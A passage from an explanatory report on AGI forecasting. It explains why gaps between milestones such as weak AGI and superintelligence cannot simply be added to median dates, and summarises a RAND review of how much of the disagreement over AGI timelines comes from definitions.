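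A replacement question starts with clean criteria but no past forecasts. Statisticians who replace an old price index with a new one run both for a while and use the overlap to convert between them. This method works badly for AGI questions because the gap between two questions isn't stable. In October 2025, the median forecast for general AI was five years and eight months after the one for weakly general AI. A year later, the gap was three years and two months. Adding the 2025 gap to the 2026 median for weakly general AI would have given a date for general AI two and a half years later than the 2026 median forecast.

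A *linking question* asks directly about the time between two milestones. One on Metaculus asks how many months will pass between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI. In the October 2026 copy of the question, the median from 357 forecasters was 28.1 months, with the middle half of the forecast between 8.45 and 117 months. Another asks for the number of years between a "silver" Turing test and AGI. In November 2025, Metaculus reported a median of 1.3 years from 41 forecasters, with the middle half between 1.06 and 2.53 years.

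Adding such a gap to the date of the first milestone doesn't give a reliable date for the second, even if the same people answer every question, because medians don't generally add. For example, adding 28.1 months to the date for weakly general AI, 3 September 2027, puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median date for general AI. Some of that odd result may also come from the model car and the other tests that delay question 5121, and some from different people answering each question.

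Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive in 1, 2 or 9 years, and superintelligence is equally likely to follow 1, 2 or 9 years later. Both medians are 2, so adding them gives 4 years. If the two waits are independent, these nine totals are equally likely:

| | Gap of 1 year | Gap of 2 years | Gap of 9 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AGI in 1 year** | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| **AGI in 2 years** | 3 | 4 | 11 |
| **AGI in 9 years** | 10 | 11 | 18 |

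In order, the totals are 2, 3, 3, 4, 10, 10, 11, 11 and 18 years. The median total is 10 years, so the sum of the medians is six years too early. A long delay at either step makes the total long, and the chance of at least one long delay is five in nine.

The answer also depends on how the two waits are related. If fast progress shortens both, so that they are always equal at 1, 2 or 9 years each, the possible totals are 2, 4 and 18 years, and the median is 4, the sum of the two medians. Averages add whether or not the waits are related, so if each wait averages 4 years, the total averages 8. But AGI forecasts often include some chance that it arrives after 2200 or never, and those forecasts have no usable average.

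A better linking question would therefore ask how long the gap would be if weak AGI arrived in, say, 2027, 2030 or 2040. A platform could then combine those answers with its full forecast for weak AGI, instead of only the median.

Even a well-designed link works only if both milestones have clear dates. The silver Turing test is a bad starting point because the contest that defined it no longer exists. If somebody counted the March 2025 study in which GPT-4.5 usually passed for human, adding 1.3 years would put AGI in the summer of 2026, which forecasters in November 2025 presumably didn't mean. A late demonstration also distorts a link. If a system could have met the weak AGI criteria in 2026 but nobody showed it until 2029, and superintelligence arrived in 2030, the recorded gap would be one year instead of four. Superintelligence could even arrive before anyone demonstrates weak AGI, so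 a question about the months "after" weak AGI needs a rule for that case.

Questions that link AGI to economic change are useful because they separate beliefs about AI from beliefs about its effects. The Metaculus user nostramus wrote a question on how many years will pass between AGI and a 25% rise in world output. That threshold is in the middle of Ajeya Cotra's range for transformative AI. On a related question, 35 Metaculus forecasters expected growth of 7.41% five years after AGI, with an upper quartile of 11.6%. People with those expectations would expect the 25% rise well over five years after AGI, if at all.

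### How much disagreement comes from definitions

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, concludes that unclear definitions drive "some, but not all" of the disagreement about AGI dates, but doesn't estimate how much. Its main evidence that definitions don't explain all of it is that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions. The three researchers whose 2023 forecasts for the same remote-work criterion differed tenfold are a good example.

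The review distinguishes three stages to explain the differences between forecasts that do come from definitions: a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it; it is used in widely adopted products; and it has measurable effects on the economy, security or society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. In war games in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

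Sarma and colleagues trace the rest of the disagreement to three issues: whether larger versions of current systems will be enough, how fast AI will spread through the economy, and how fast it will improve once it can do much of its own research. Which of these matter depends on the definition. The speed of adoption has little effect on when AI could first pass a set of tests, but it may determine when world output grows by 25%. Two people can therefore agree on when AI will pass the tests and differ by decades on when that growth will occur, so the share of disagreement that comes from definitions isn't fixed. The effect of definitions also varied on a small scale in the tournament, where switching questions moved the superforecasters' date by 17 years and the experts' by only 10.

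The review also argues that Metaculus dates are probably too early as forecasts of AGI, because precise criteria set a narrower target that is easier to reach. That is plausible for exams, but it doesn't hold for every criterion. A question that requires a robot to build a model car, or that depends on a contest no longer held, can stay open after a broadly capable system exists.

The review confuses two definitions in one passage. It describes the "every task" wording from the AI Impacts survey as the ability to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", which comes from an older survey and is a much lower bar. Someone who relied on that passage would think the surveyed researchers had forecast the automation of most professions by 2047, when they were asked about machines that outperform people at every task. The review's summary gives the right meaning. Language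 models drafted most of the text and human researchers checked it, but mistakes like this also happen without AI because so many surveys use the same few names for different things.
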